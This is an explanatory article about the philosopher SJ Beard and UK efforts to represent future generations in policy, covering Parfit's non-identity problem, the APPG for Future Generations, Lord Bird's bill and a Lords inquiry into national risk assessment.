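# SJ Beard on representing future generations in UK policy and governance

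## Who SJ Beard is, and why future people lack a voice

SJ Beard is a philosopher who studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparable collapse or loss of prospects. Beard uses they/them pronouns, and records up to about 2021 list them as Simon Beard. They joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2016. With colleagues there and in Parliament, they tried to change how the UK government treats future generations, meaning people not yet born, who have interests in today's decisions but no vote. Beard helped set up a parliamentary group for future generations and gave evidence on extreme risks to the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Extreme risks have very severe and often global effects, whether or not they threaten human survival.

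### From the Lords to Cambridge

Beard studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then looked for somewhere to use the philosophy. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, they described getting a House of Lords security pass and waiting around meeting rooms in case a peer wanted help with a speech. They had never heard of another freelance researcher there. Campaigning organisations including Scope and Dignity in Dying also used Beard's research, according to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment. The work taught Beard how policy gets made, but "none of these people wanted a philosopher".

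So Beard went back to universities. Their staff biography at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *SJ Beard*, lists a master's in philosophy and public policy and a doctorate, both from the London School of Economics. The doctorate dealt with the last part of *Reasons and Persons*, the 1984 book in which the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit set out most of the modern problems about what we owe to future people. Beard once travelled to Sweden, where Parfit was receiving a prize, and asked to talk over some ideas, but Parfit said no. Beard sent him the thesis anyway and kept him informed of changes. Shortly before the thesis was due, Parfit told Beard he had read it and thought it brilliant, and invited Beard to Oxford.

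Beard next held a research post on population ethics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then moved to CSER. Beard's employment there began in April 2016, according to *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's own account of the centre's influence on policy.

Beard also stood for Parliament as the Liberal Democrat candidate in Dartford at the 2015 and 2017 general elections. They came fourth of six both times, with 1,454 votes and then 1,428, according to Who Can I Vote For?'s *Simon Beard*. They told Hear This Idea that they ran partly to meet people outside academic life and partly to learn how research turns into policy, since nobody "randomly turns academic research into policy decisions". They concluded that an idea has little chance in politics unless a six-year-old could follow it or a friendly journalist could turn it into a story.

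The latest biography, Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, is in Beard's own words. It lists their current posts as research affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. They also teach AI strategy with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and published a book, *Existential Hope*, in 2025. Foresight Institute's podcast page, *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person*, still describes them as a CSER researcher.

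### Why ministers look no further than the next election

A government decision about energy, nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens can affect people for centuries, but only living adults vote on the government that makes it. Prevention costs money now, while its benefits come later, often long after the minister has left office, and if it works nobody sees anything happen. Voters can see that a library has stayed open, so a minister who cares equally about prevention and the library will still find the library safer to fund.

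Beard argued this in their own name during the 2017 campaign. In *We need to talk about existential risk*, an article for the party supporters' website Lib Dem Voice, they estimated that adequate protection would cost developed countries 2–3% of GDP. That included 1% to limit extreme climate change, 0.7% for global poverty and public health and 0.3% for natural disasters, with further money for international bodies and research. They wrote that spending this much on intangible threats can look like an electoral liability, and that governments will not take the threats seriously until they can act without fear of losing office.

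The figure is a rough estimate, as Beard acknowledged. The article adds up separate spending targets but gives no reasoning to support Beard's claim that the total would secure humanity's survival for many generations. The explanation of the neglect does not depend on the figure, though. A commenter who had worked in emergency planning recognised the pattern, saying that most people never notice good planning and many of those who do will think the money was wasted.

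In an interview the same month, Talking Humanities' *The philosopher who tries to do things the Athenian way* (2017), Beard said that we often act wrongly because we ignore the interests of future people, "or even our own future interests". These two kinds of neglect need different remedies. A thirty-year-old whom the government neglects today can vote against it, or its successors, for another fifty years, but someone born in 2150 will have no vote in that time. If voters thought further ahead, they would do much to protect their own old age, but they would protect people born in 2150 only as far as they cared about strangers who do not exist yet.

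CSER as a body made the same point. According to the University of Cambridge, future generations have neither a voice nor a vote, and the centre's researchers consider this an ethical problem that needs attention. None of these statements includes a measurement of how badly governments neglect the future. The case rests on incentives and on the assumption that people who do not yet exist can have a claim on us, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to defend.

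### The non-identity problem

Suppose a community can either conserve its fish, timber and fuel or deplete them. Compared with conservation, depletion would make life slightly better for the people now alive but much worse for centuries afterward, though still worth living. Nearly everyone thinks depletion is the wrong choice, and the obvious reason is that it harms the people who come later.

Suppose a woman lives two hundred years after the community chose depletion, and her life is hard but she is glad to have it. She would not have been better off if the community had conserved, because she would never have existed. If her parents had conceived a child at even a slightly different moment, a different sperm would have met the egg and a different person would have resulted. A policy this large changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and the changes spread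 until, after some generations, the two policies have produced entirely different sets of people. So depletion was worse for nobody, since it did not make this woman or anyone alive alongside her worse off, and the generation that chose it benefited.

The problem also depends on a premise that Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, called the Narrow Telic Principle, which holds that one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. The principle sounds like common sense, but it implies that depletion was no worse than conservation, which Parfit thought plainly false. In one of his examples, a cheap energy policy heats the planet, and the resulting floods and droughts kill many people centuries later. The alternative policy would not have been better even for the people killed.

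For most of his career, Parfit tried to solve this problem without identifying a victim. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life, whoever they are. This gives the right verdict on depletion but is hard to reconcile with the idea of representation, because a representative normally speaks for somebody whose interests are at stake. On this impersonal view, nobody has a complaint if we fail to defend the better future. Other philosophers take what Parfit called a Two-Tier View, on which we have some reason to avoid such outcomes, but a weaker one than if they were worse for particular people. If that is right, a government could justifiably give less weight to damage two centuries away simply because the damage changes who is there to suffer it.

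### Good for someone, but not better for them

Parfit changed his mind in the 2017 paper. He sent a draft to a journal on 1 January that year, the day before he died. In it he denied that benefiting someone must mean making them better off than they would otherwise have been. He argued that causing someone to exist with a life worth living is good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he called this an existential benefit. He built a Wide Principle on it, under which one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, even if the two outcomes contain different people.

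Invented numbers can illustrate how this applies to the example. A life that is neither good nor bad scores zero. Depletion leads to people whose lives score 20, and conservation would have led to different people whose lives scored 80. Nobody at 20 would otherwise have had 80, so nobody is worse off. But depletion does 20 units of good for each person, while conservation would have done 80, so depletion is worse for reasons that have to do with people.

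Many philosophers regard this as a trick with words. To them, saying that existing is good for me and that not existing is not good for me amounts to saying that existing is better for me, which Parfit agreed nobody could claim. Beard told Hear This Idea that they think the answer is brilliant and that "the vast majority of people think it makes no sense whatsoever".

Parfit's reply to the suspicion is stronger than the slogan. If we cause a man called Sam to exist and his life consists of fifty years of suffering, most people will say that this is bad for Sam. Yet never existing would not have been better for him, because there would have been no Sam. Anyone who accepts that we harmed him therefore accepts a harm that involves no comparison, and needs to explain why benefits should work differently. A critic can still deny that we harmed Sam, but that is an uncomfortable position.

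Parfit died before he closed the gap between saying that an outcome is worse and saying that someone acted wrongly. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, a colleague at CSER, took up the question in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019). They applied Parfit's idea to human extinction, where the alternative to future people is no people at all, and addressed it to contractualists, philosophers who follow T. M. Scanlon in thinking that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. One of them, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, had argued that a person who never exists bears no burden, so nobody can object to extinction on that person's behalf. Beard and Kaczmarek answered that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in. People also have an interest in receiving benefits, and the person to consult is the one who would have lived and been glad of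 it.

This could imply too much, because if everyone we fail to create has a claim against us, then almost anything we do wrongs somebody. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this problem by treating existential claims as a different kind of claim, over which the claims of people who actually exist may take priority. This is sensible, but it has a political drawback. It gets future people a hearing but leaves open how much they count, which is what a finance minister will mostly want to know.

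They also acknowledged that nothing in the paper could force an unwilling contractualist to change position. Finneron-Burns, one such contractualist, objected in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that the two had simply assumed that existential benefits exist and matter. She was responding to a companion paper, Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, which argues instead that extinction would wrong our forebears by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Parfit's argument about Sam goes some way towards showing that existential benefits exist, but how much they matter is harder to settle.

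If Parfit's answer fails, much of the practical case still holds. Depleting resources is still wrong under his older, impersonal principle, and a badly prepared government also endangers many people who are already alive. But the failure would undermine the stronger claim that future people are themselves owed something, and therefore owed a voice.

### Fair between parents, unfair between children

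Beard's sole-authored paper *What Is Unfair about Unequal Brute Luck? An Intergenerational Puzzle* (2019) approaches duties between generations differently. It compares two children who both exist, so the non-identity problem does not arise.

The target is luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Two couples start out equal, but one is thrifty and hard-working and the other is neither. The first couple ends up better off, which is fair by luck egalitarian standards. Then each couple has a child, and the poorer couple's child has a worse start in life without having chosen it. Moving money between the parents would fix that, but it would also spare the careless couple the results of their choices at the careful couple's expense. Compensating the child in adulthood would respect the parents' choices,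 but childhood poverty does lasting damage, and making up for it later may cost so much that both children bear a burden their parents never had.

Beard traced the puzzle to the habit of objecting to luck only for its effect on how goods are distributed. If unequal luck is unfair in itself, the solution is to remove it at the source by redistributing between parents while their children grow up. In CRASSH's *Q&A What is unfair about unequal brute luck*, an interview for a Cambridge humanities centre, Beard concluded more generally that an inequality people can justify among themselves may stop being justified once they have children. Beard connected the subject with their own privileged childhood.

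The University of Cambridge account cites this paper as the centre's research on obligations to future generations, but the paper is much narrower than that. It supports the idea that an arrangement can be fair to everyone who made it and unfair to those who inherit it. It concerns children growing up alongside each other and does not cover extinction, people living centuries from now or Parliament.

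### The British machinery

People who wanted the British state to consider future generations had a few existing channels. The easiest to set up is an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers that meets to discuss one subject and has no official powers. It often has a secretariat, the outside people or body that run its events and papers. The group lapses whenever Parliament dissolves for a general election. A select committee, which has more standing, is an official committee of either House that takes evidence on a subject and reports to that House. An MP or peer who is not a minister can also propose a law through a private member's bill, though few of these pass.

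Inside government, the main document on risk is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified ranking of the risks facing the country. The government publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. Because the ranking lists dangers one by one, it does not easily capture systemic risk, which arises from how connected systems fail together and cannot be attributed to a single outside event. It also has to cover events that have never happened. For these, officials can use foresight, a set of structured methods for thinking about possible futures to inform decisions, particularly horizon scanning, which searches for early signs of threats and opportunities.

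## From a Cambridge paper to a parliamentary group and a bill

The parliamentary group that Beard helped set up grew out of a student research project. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, worked with Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan on how governments elsewhere had tried to represent future generations. All three came from the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that CSER had helped start in 2016. CSER researchers supervised their paper, according to the University of Cambridge, and it appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018. Beard later co-edited the anthology that reprinted it as Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*.

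The three spent little time on philosophy. They acknowledged the non-identity problem, assumed that society cares about future people anyway, and asked which institutions had done anything for them. They looked at whether each institution had affected decisions, made public debate about the long term clearer, and survived. They admitted that the effect on decisions is a vague criterion, because the institutions had such different jobs. Survival is far easier to observe, and much of their argument depends on it.

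### Six attempts to represent the future

| Place | Body | Years | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future, in parliament | since 1993 | research and advise |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations, in parliament | 2001–2006 | propose laws and, in effect, veto them |
| Scotland | Futures Forum, at arm's length from parliament | since 2005 | research and hold public events |
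| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | investigate complaints and go to court |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, in the prime minister's office | since 2009 | research and train civil servants |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner | since 2016 | review public bodies and make recommendations |

Israel's commissioner could comment on any bill that affected future generations and could delay those that failed them. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave the commission a five-year mandate and did not appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended. The stated reason was money, but members also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

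Hungary's commissioner had to be a lawyer with environmental expertise and no recent party ties. The office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many successfully, and could call on the police to stop activity that damaged the environment. Then the Fidesz party won power and wrote a new constitution, which merged Hungary's four commissioners into one post and sharply cut this commissioner's powers and budget. Jones and colleagues thought it likely that the commissioner had made enemies by interfering with government and private interests.

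Finland's committee has no formal power over legislation, yet it has outlasted all the others. Its 17 members are sitting MPs, drawn from the parties in proportion to their seats, so its findings carry political weight and members can press them informally. When governments report on the country's future, they have tended to adopt the committee's responses. The committee also started with cross-party support, and Finland already had a community of futures researchers.

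The students learned less from the remaining three. Singapore's centre trains officials in scenario planning and in spotting weak signals of major change, but one party had governed there for half a century, so ministers had less reason to fixate on the next election. Scotland's forum held more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but nobody could say how these had affected policy. The Welsh commissioner was too new to judge. Jones and colleagues did notice one reason why Wales had legislated. In 2010 the UK government had scrapped its own Sustainable Development Commission, which had no statutory protection, and Welsh politicians had taken note.

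They concluded that politicians reject institutions that get too much power too early, and that a UK body should begin with monitoring, research and advice. They acknowledged that a body weak enough for politicians to tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone, but chose feasible proposals because they thought a small step was better than none.

The evidence for this rule is thin because it rests on two abolitions, each with another possible explanation. Israel's commission had a fixed term and a budget problem, and Hungary's new government was rewriting the whole constitution. Too much power may well be dangerous for a new institution, but having little is clearly no protection, since ministers abolished the Sustainable Development Commission even though it could only analyse and advise.

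### The recommendations

Jones and colleagues made seven recommendations for the UK:

- MPs and peers should form an APPG on future generations, which takes only about ten interested parliamentarians.
- A new law should oblige the government to describe the long-term risks of each of its bills in the Explanatory Notes, the plain-language guide that accompanies a bill.
- CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar organisations should form an expert panel to advise government.
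- If Parliament ever passes a British Bill of Rights, it should include rights for future generations.
- In the longer term, a joint committee of MPs and peers should check every government bill against the interests of future generations, as an existing joint committee does for human rights.
- Any new institution should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental damage.
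- Campaigners outside Parliament should build cross-party support for all of this.

Jones and colleagues rejected the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a third house of Parliament, made up of "Guardians" chosen by lot like a jury, who could veto laws that threatened the basic needs of future people. They thought the veto would doom the proposal. They also rejected an annual Commons debate as tokenism, and a Royal Commission because such commissions usually tackle one question and then disband.

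### The group in Parliament

The students carried out the first and cheapest recommendation before the paper was in print. The APPG for Future Generations formed in October 2017, with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and Lord Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, among its officers. Beard spoke at the founding meeting about technologies whose potential may stay unclear for years, even though governments can steer them most easily in those early years. According to CSER's report of the meeting, Beard wanted regulators to learn from the debate that developers were already having.

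By the public launch on 22 January 2018, 17 other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner, and students were running the secretariat from CSER's offices. CSER's launch announcement said that Cambridge students created the group, but the University of Cambridge later wrote that CSER researchers created it, working with MPs and peers. The earlier, more modest account is probably closer to the truth, because the university was writing for a national assessment that rewards influence outside academia.

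The group then held a series of five events called "Managing Technological Risks". Beard gave one of the talks and wrote the report summarising the series' findings. The first meeting, on 5 June 2018, was about "black sky" events, which are long power cuts over a wide area. The group's unsigned write-up, *Infrastructure Resilience and Black Sky Hazards*, lists six possible triggers, including a cyber-attack, a solar storm and ordinary bad weather. In 2015 Storm Desmond disrupted the power supply to more than 100,000 people, and engineers had to bring in generators from as far away as Northern Ireland.

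Lord Toby Harris, who coordinated work on electricity resilience in the UK, described what would follow a power failure. Hospitals have backup generators but depend on water and transport systems that do not. Mobile phone masts have batteries that last a few hours. Sewage pumps seldom have a protected supply, and refrigeration would fail, along with the food chain that relies on it. These linked failures are an example of systemic risk. Harris argued that years of cutting costs had removed the spare capacity that would have stopped one failure from causing another.

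Julius Weitzdörfer, a colleague of Beard's at CSER, argued that such risks are neglected because of a market failure as well as for political reasons, since everyone uses the grid but nobody has enough reason to pay for its resilience. His remedies included renewing the contract for the European satellites that warn of solar flares, and keeping Britain's electricity links with the EU, which he expected to meet 20% of the country's needs. The write-up's main finding about the role of government is more general, that it should bring officials, industry and academics together to prepare.

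A July 2018 meeting covered AI safety. In May 2019 the group held a joint session with the APPG on Climate Change about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. CSER's *APPG for Future Generations* (2019) counts this session as the fourth meeting. Specialists spoke to legislators at these events, and arranging such meetings is most of what an APPG can do.

### Lord Bird's bill

The group's most ambitious cause came from Lord John Bird, who founded *The Big Issue*, the magazine that homeless people sell on the street. He had long argued that government pays for emergencies when it could prevent them. By his analysis, 80% of spending on poverty went on coping and only 20% on prevention or cure. He became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER the following month to discuss a bill and a campaign, Today for Tomorrow. CSER researchers advised on drafting the bill,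 and Bird testified for the University of Cambridge that the draft would not exist without the centre's work.

His model was the Welsh Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act also sets national wellbeing goals and creates a commissioner to monitor progress. A public body may decline to follow one of the commissioner's recommendations if it explains publicly what it will do instead, so Jones and colleagues were wrong to describe the recommendations as binding.

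As Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, reported from the launch in the Lords, Bird's version would have:

- applied a future generations test to every new policy;
- had a citizens' assembly agree national wellbeing goals;
- created a UK commissioner and a parliamentary committee for future generations;
- required budgets to measure and increase preventive spending.

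According to a House of Lords Library summary, certain companies would also have had to report on how their activities affected the wellbeing goals. The committee came directly from the recommendations of Jones and colleagues, and the test served the same purpose as their Explanatory Notes proposal but applied more widely.

The group had also prepared a briefing, *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), which Bird used in drafting the bill. It goes through the Welsh Act part by part and notes where Westminster would need something different. For instance, defence and national security are not Welsh responsibilities, so a UK law would need its own rules on extreme risks. The briefing proposes a national risk assessment that looks at least 25 years ahead, whereas the existing one looked two years ahead. It also suggests several commissioners instead of one, because Israel's commission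 had depended too heavily on the personality of its head. A later draft of the bill adopted that idea, with a commission drawn from all four nations of the UK.

Bird first introduced the bill in October 2019 and brought it back after the general election that December. In March 2020 the government replied that it could not support the bill "as it stands". The group's secretariat then helped redraft it to appeal more to Conservatives, who had a large Commons majority. The new version came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills in May 2021, and only three peers spoke against it in debate. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, introduced a companion bill in the Commons that June. Both bills fell when the parliamentary session ended in April 2022, as unfinished private members' bills do.

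### Burden, will and authority

Lord Bethell, a Conservative peer, criticised the Welsh model on practical grounds in a Lords debate on future generations in June 2019. According to *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill*, he objected that the Act burdens public bodies by making them consider future generations at every level, down to local decisions about class sizes. The briefing proposes placing the duty on the people who set an organisation's strategy and leaving everyday decisions alone. That seems right, and little would be lost, since few decisions about class sizes will affect people in 2150.

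A harder objection to answer is that laws and commissioners cannot create the political will they depend on. Hungary's commissioner had a statute and a constitutional right to enforce, but neither helped once a hostile party controlled parliament. The British position is weaker still, because any Parliament can repeal what an earlier one passed. There were signs of this problem in the bill's own campaign. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties took part in five-minute sessions with young supporters of the bill, but only 16 parliamentarians signed the letter asking the prime minister to introduce it. When the group wrote to the Attorney General about the rights of future generations, the reply was that existing mechanisms were sufficient.

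Jones and colleagues had anticipated this, so they wanted an APPG and a civil society campaign before any statute. They also pointed to laws such as the Climate Change Act 2008 as signs that Parliament can commit itself to a longer view. There is some further support from Wales, where the commissioner's office said the Welsh Act had emboldened officials who already wanted to think long term to challenge colleagues who did not. However, the office was assessing the law that created it. Such a law may keep these officials going between elections, but there is little sign here that it changes anyone else's mind.

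Another problem is who could authorise anyone to speak for future people, who cannot remove a commissioner for misjudging what they want, as voters can remove an MP. Future people's interests may also conflict, and their representative then has to choose between them, as happened when the Welsh Act helped stop an extension of the M4 motorway. The briefing cites this case as a conflict between two long-term interests, infrastructure and the environment.

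No institution can get consent from people who do not yet exist, so the best available response is to give their representative less authority. A commissioner who can only demand an explanation leaves the decision to politicians elected by living voters. Living people can also help set the goals. Wales held a national conversation before it legislated, and Bird wanted a citizens' assembly. This argument supports having an adviser, but it would not have justified Israel's veto. It also means that the commissioner's mandate comes from living people, who have decided they want someone to keep raising the subject.

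### What the group achieved

The group grew quickly once it had paid staff. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over the secretariat from student volunteers in March 2019, when the group had 23 members. By January 2021 it had 100. Brian and Hilton (2021), *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, is the secretariat's own assessment of the year to June 2021. By then the group had 108 members, including 38 Labour and 29 Conservative members, and a typical event drew 13 parliamentarians. The group had met 59% of its targets, against a goal of 80%.

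Brian and Hilton claimed that the group had contributed to two policy changes that year. The Scottish National Party (SNP) had promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, after the group helped an SNP politician, Philippa Whitford, draft a conference resolution. The UK government had also promised to review how it assesses risk, after Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on the subject. For each change, Brian and Hilton estimated how much credit the group deserved (attribution) and how likely it was that the change would not have happened without the group (the counterfactual).

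| Change | Importance | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish promise of a law | medium | 95% | 95% |
| UK review of risk assessment | high | 85% | 67% |

They reached these percentages by judgement and gave their reasons. For the risk review, they cited an email from the Cabinet Office and a thank-you letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser. They first put the chance that the government would have acted anyway at under 10%, then raised it to about a third because success had come so easily that officials might already have been planning a review. The 95% for Scotland is harder to accept, because the Welsh commissioner had helped and other charities were already pressing for a sustainable development law, a name the SNP preferred to the group's.

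The secretariat cost £63,500 over the 13 months, and Brian and Hilton estimated the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000. If we multiply each success by its two percentages, the two successes count as about one and a half, and the cost per success rises to roughly £43,000. That would still be remarkably cheap if the promises led to anything. The charity adviser Founders Pledge recommended the group based on much the same list of successes. Both Founders Pledge and the secretariat added a Lords committee on risk planning to the list.

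Sam Hilton reviewed the group's record in December 2025 in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He found noticeable improvements in how the government assesses risk, though he called the overall change incremental. Scotland had made minimal progress, and he thought a new commissioner there somewhat unlikely. "A government commitment does not a policy change make", he wrote. He also concluded that narrower work on specific risks might have achieved more than trying to improve government in general.

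By then the group had disappeared and come back. Money was short, and from 2022 Baylon ran the secretariat more or less alone. Under Hilton the group had concentrated on risk management and pandemics, and under Baylon it turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton said members' interests still guided the work, but the change of staff had a big effect. It is uncomfortable that the priorities of a body meant to speak for future generations depended partly on who staffed it.

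In early 2024 Baylon had to leave for the United States to care for family, and there was no money for a replacement. The group lost its registration that March. Baylon began to rebuild it in mid-2025, and by November it was registered again, had new officers, and was holding events. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking began in 2019 and took evidence from former ministers and heads of the civil service, but had still produced only an unpublished draft.

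## How Beard wanted government to assess and foresee extreme risks

On 13 January 2021, ten months into the Covid-19 pandemic, Beard gave evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which the APPG's secretariat claimed to have helped create. The session was about technology, and Beard made some remarks on AI and engineering, but their main complaint applied to extreme risks of every kind. They thought the NSRA, the government's ranking of risks, led ministers to prepare for the wrong things (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

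### How officials rank risks

The House of Lords committee described the method in its final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Officials listed about 130 risks in the 2019 edition. For each one, a department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Officials scored the scenario from one to five for both its likelihood over the next two years and its impact, then plotted the scores on a grid. Each risk had one department responsible for preparing for it.

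Sam Hilton of the APPG's secretariat, who was also a CSER research affiliate, pointed out in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that this scoring system gives the top score for deaths to any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. Covid-19, with more than 100,000 British deaths, therefore gets the same score as a disaster that kills 1,001 people. The lower bands rise roughly fivefold at each step, and if the scale continued in the same way, Covid-19 would have scored seven or eight.

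### What the ranking missed

Beard's first criticism was that the NSRA covers only the immediate future. The government has to act early on a new technology, but its danger may take years to reach its full extent. Hilton added that officials had looked five years ahead until 2019, when they cut the period to two.

Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office team that compiles the assessment, told the committee that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and know less about its direction over a long one. That is true, but the length of the period has a large effect on how risks rank. Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of happening every year, while another cannot happen for two years and then has a 5% chance every year. A two-year assessment would give the first a 2% chance and leave out the second, even though the second is much more likely over 15 years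 (49% compared with 14%).

Beard also objected that the NSRA treats risks as events that come from outside, saying its entries were "just bad things that might happen". Five of Beard's colleagues at CSER, including Avin and Sundaram, made this argument more fully in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission Beard did not co-write. They recommended splitting each extreme risk into three parts: the vital system that a threat damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and our failure to prevent or contain it. An earthquake, for example, becomes a major risk only where people have built infrastructure that it can bring down. A government can't stop earthquakes, but it can change its building rules, an option that is easy to overlook when risks are listed as outside events.

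The third criticism was that the NSRA splits risks up and gives a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to systemic risks. Beard gave no count to support this ranking, but pointed out that computer networks can fail because of bugs, accidents and natural disasters as well as hackers, and that the food supply now depends on several technologies at once.

Jim Hall, who studies infrastructure, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team had tested caused other infrastructure to fail. About 15% of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. Hilton found that officials do identify linked risks in the NSRA, but he was less sure that departments made enough use of this when they planned. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that reviews natural hazards, warned that no country had solved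 the problem of assessing systemic risk, which Beard wanted government to pay more attention to.

Finally, Beard criticised the secrecy, because a classified assessment does not get the scrutiny or peer review that Beard would expect for their own work. They blamed a "security mindset" and argued that the worst risks are global anyway. They thought Britain could gain talent and influence by taking a lead on these risks. David Blagden, a security specialist at Exeter, accepted that some secrecy about attacks is justified but thought secrecy did harm elsewhere, because outsiders cannot challenge assumptions they never see. Lisk said even some of the public bodies in his partnership lacked the clearance to review everything.

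The committee's members read the less secret of the two versions in June 2021 and concluded that much of it should be public, which is the best support for Beard's position here.

### Weapons and influenza

Beard gave the committee two examples of what goes wrong. The first came from a recent analysis of the Ministry of Defence that Beard presented as joint work. Beard welcomed the ministry's practice of assessing the risks of new technology before buying it, but said the ministry considered only present conditions and ignored the other technologies that the equipment would have to work alongside in 10, 20 or 30 years. Beard named no weapon or system, so the example is hard to check. Avin and colleagues recommended a remedy that fits this problem. They wanted risk assessment to start when a technology is first developed, and someone to remain accountable for the technology throughout its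 life.

The second example was the pandemic. According to Beard, the government's 2018 biosecurity strategy covered natural and artificial diseases together and recommended general preparations such as stockpiling protective equipment and investing in laboratories. But the NSRA, which singled out influenza, had more influence on policy.

Hilton's evidence supports much of this. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the government estimated that emerging infectious diseases could kill up to 100 people. The Department of Health planned for influenza and did not discuss lockdowns. Officials told Hilton that the 2017 estimates were justifiable given the evidence they had, but he cited research published at the time that warned other kinds of pandemic could kill millions.

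Beard was too generous to the strategy, though. Opi Outhwaite, a legal scholar, told the committee that those who wrote the strategy had not properly understood that a pandemic of animal origin would reach the UK. The committee found that the government had never fully implemented the strategy. A better risk assessment might have stopped officials from focusing too narrowly on influenza, but it would not have made anyone buy the protective equipment.

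### Foresight without prophecy

If the NSRA looks too little at the future, the obvious remedy is more foresight. Beard recommended it but told the committee "There is no magic here". On their account, the purpose is to bring together people who each know part of the answer. The process has four steps:

1. Assemble people with very different knowledge and experience, including people who may already be living with a problem that others have yet to notice.
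2. Have them share what they know, so that everyone can see what everyone else sees.
3. Use a structured procedure to turn this into common judgements, such as a list of priorities for policy.
4. Publish who took part, what they did and how it affected decisions, so that anyone wrongly left out can object and join next time.

Beard thought the last step mattered most. They said the process can fail when participants defer to whoever seems to be the expert, or decide that nothing they say will change anything. People need to feel bold enough to disagree and safe when they do, which Beard expected government to find difficult.

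Beard left the technical detail to a written submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations*. A group led by Clarissa Rios Rojas produced it, so its methods can't be credited to Beard. The group had adapted techniques from other fields and was still working out how to evaluate them. Like Beard, it recommended broad participation and transparency.

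Avin and colleagues identified the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) as one of the centre's methods. In the usual version, each person researches a question and privately makes an estimate. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these. This addresses Beard's worry about deference, because nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. The centre also uses "red teams" to think of scenarios that the others have missed.

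Beard said that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, can make very good predictions about 12 months ahead. They said there was no real evidence that any individual is better than any other beyond that. Both claims can now be checked.

The first part was a fair summary, since the tournaments that identified these people mostly covered the following year or so. The second part now looks too strong. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led that research, and colleagues later examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), they reported that specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. So some people can forecast more than a year ahead on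 some subjects, particularly those that change slowly.

The evidence supports Beard's caution more strongly for new technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about progress in AI. On average, both groups gave less than a 10% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. The case for Beard's process doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, because a group can prepare for several futures without knowing which one will happen.

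### What the committee adopted

The committee reported in December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses and receiving 99 written submissions. It agreed with all four of Beard's criticisms in substance. It also asked the government to renew the biosecurity strategy, with a plan for carrying it out, and to make more use of futures techniques.

| Subject | What the committee proposed | What the government has since done |
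|---|---|---|
| Time span | five years, with annual updates | five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for attacks |
| Long-term risks | an added 15-year assessment for slow, unlikely and very serious risks | a separate public analysis of slow-moving risks |
| Openness | publish the less secret version, except where national security is at stake | a fuller public register, with the NSRA itself still classified |
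| Linked failures | scenarios in which one failure causes others | a new method that considers how risks depend on each other |
| Oversight | an independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | a Head of Resilience and a Cabinet committee |

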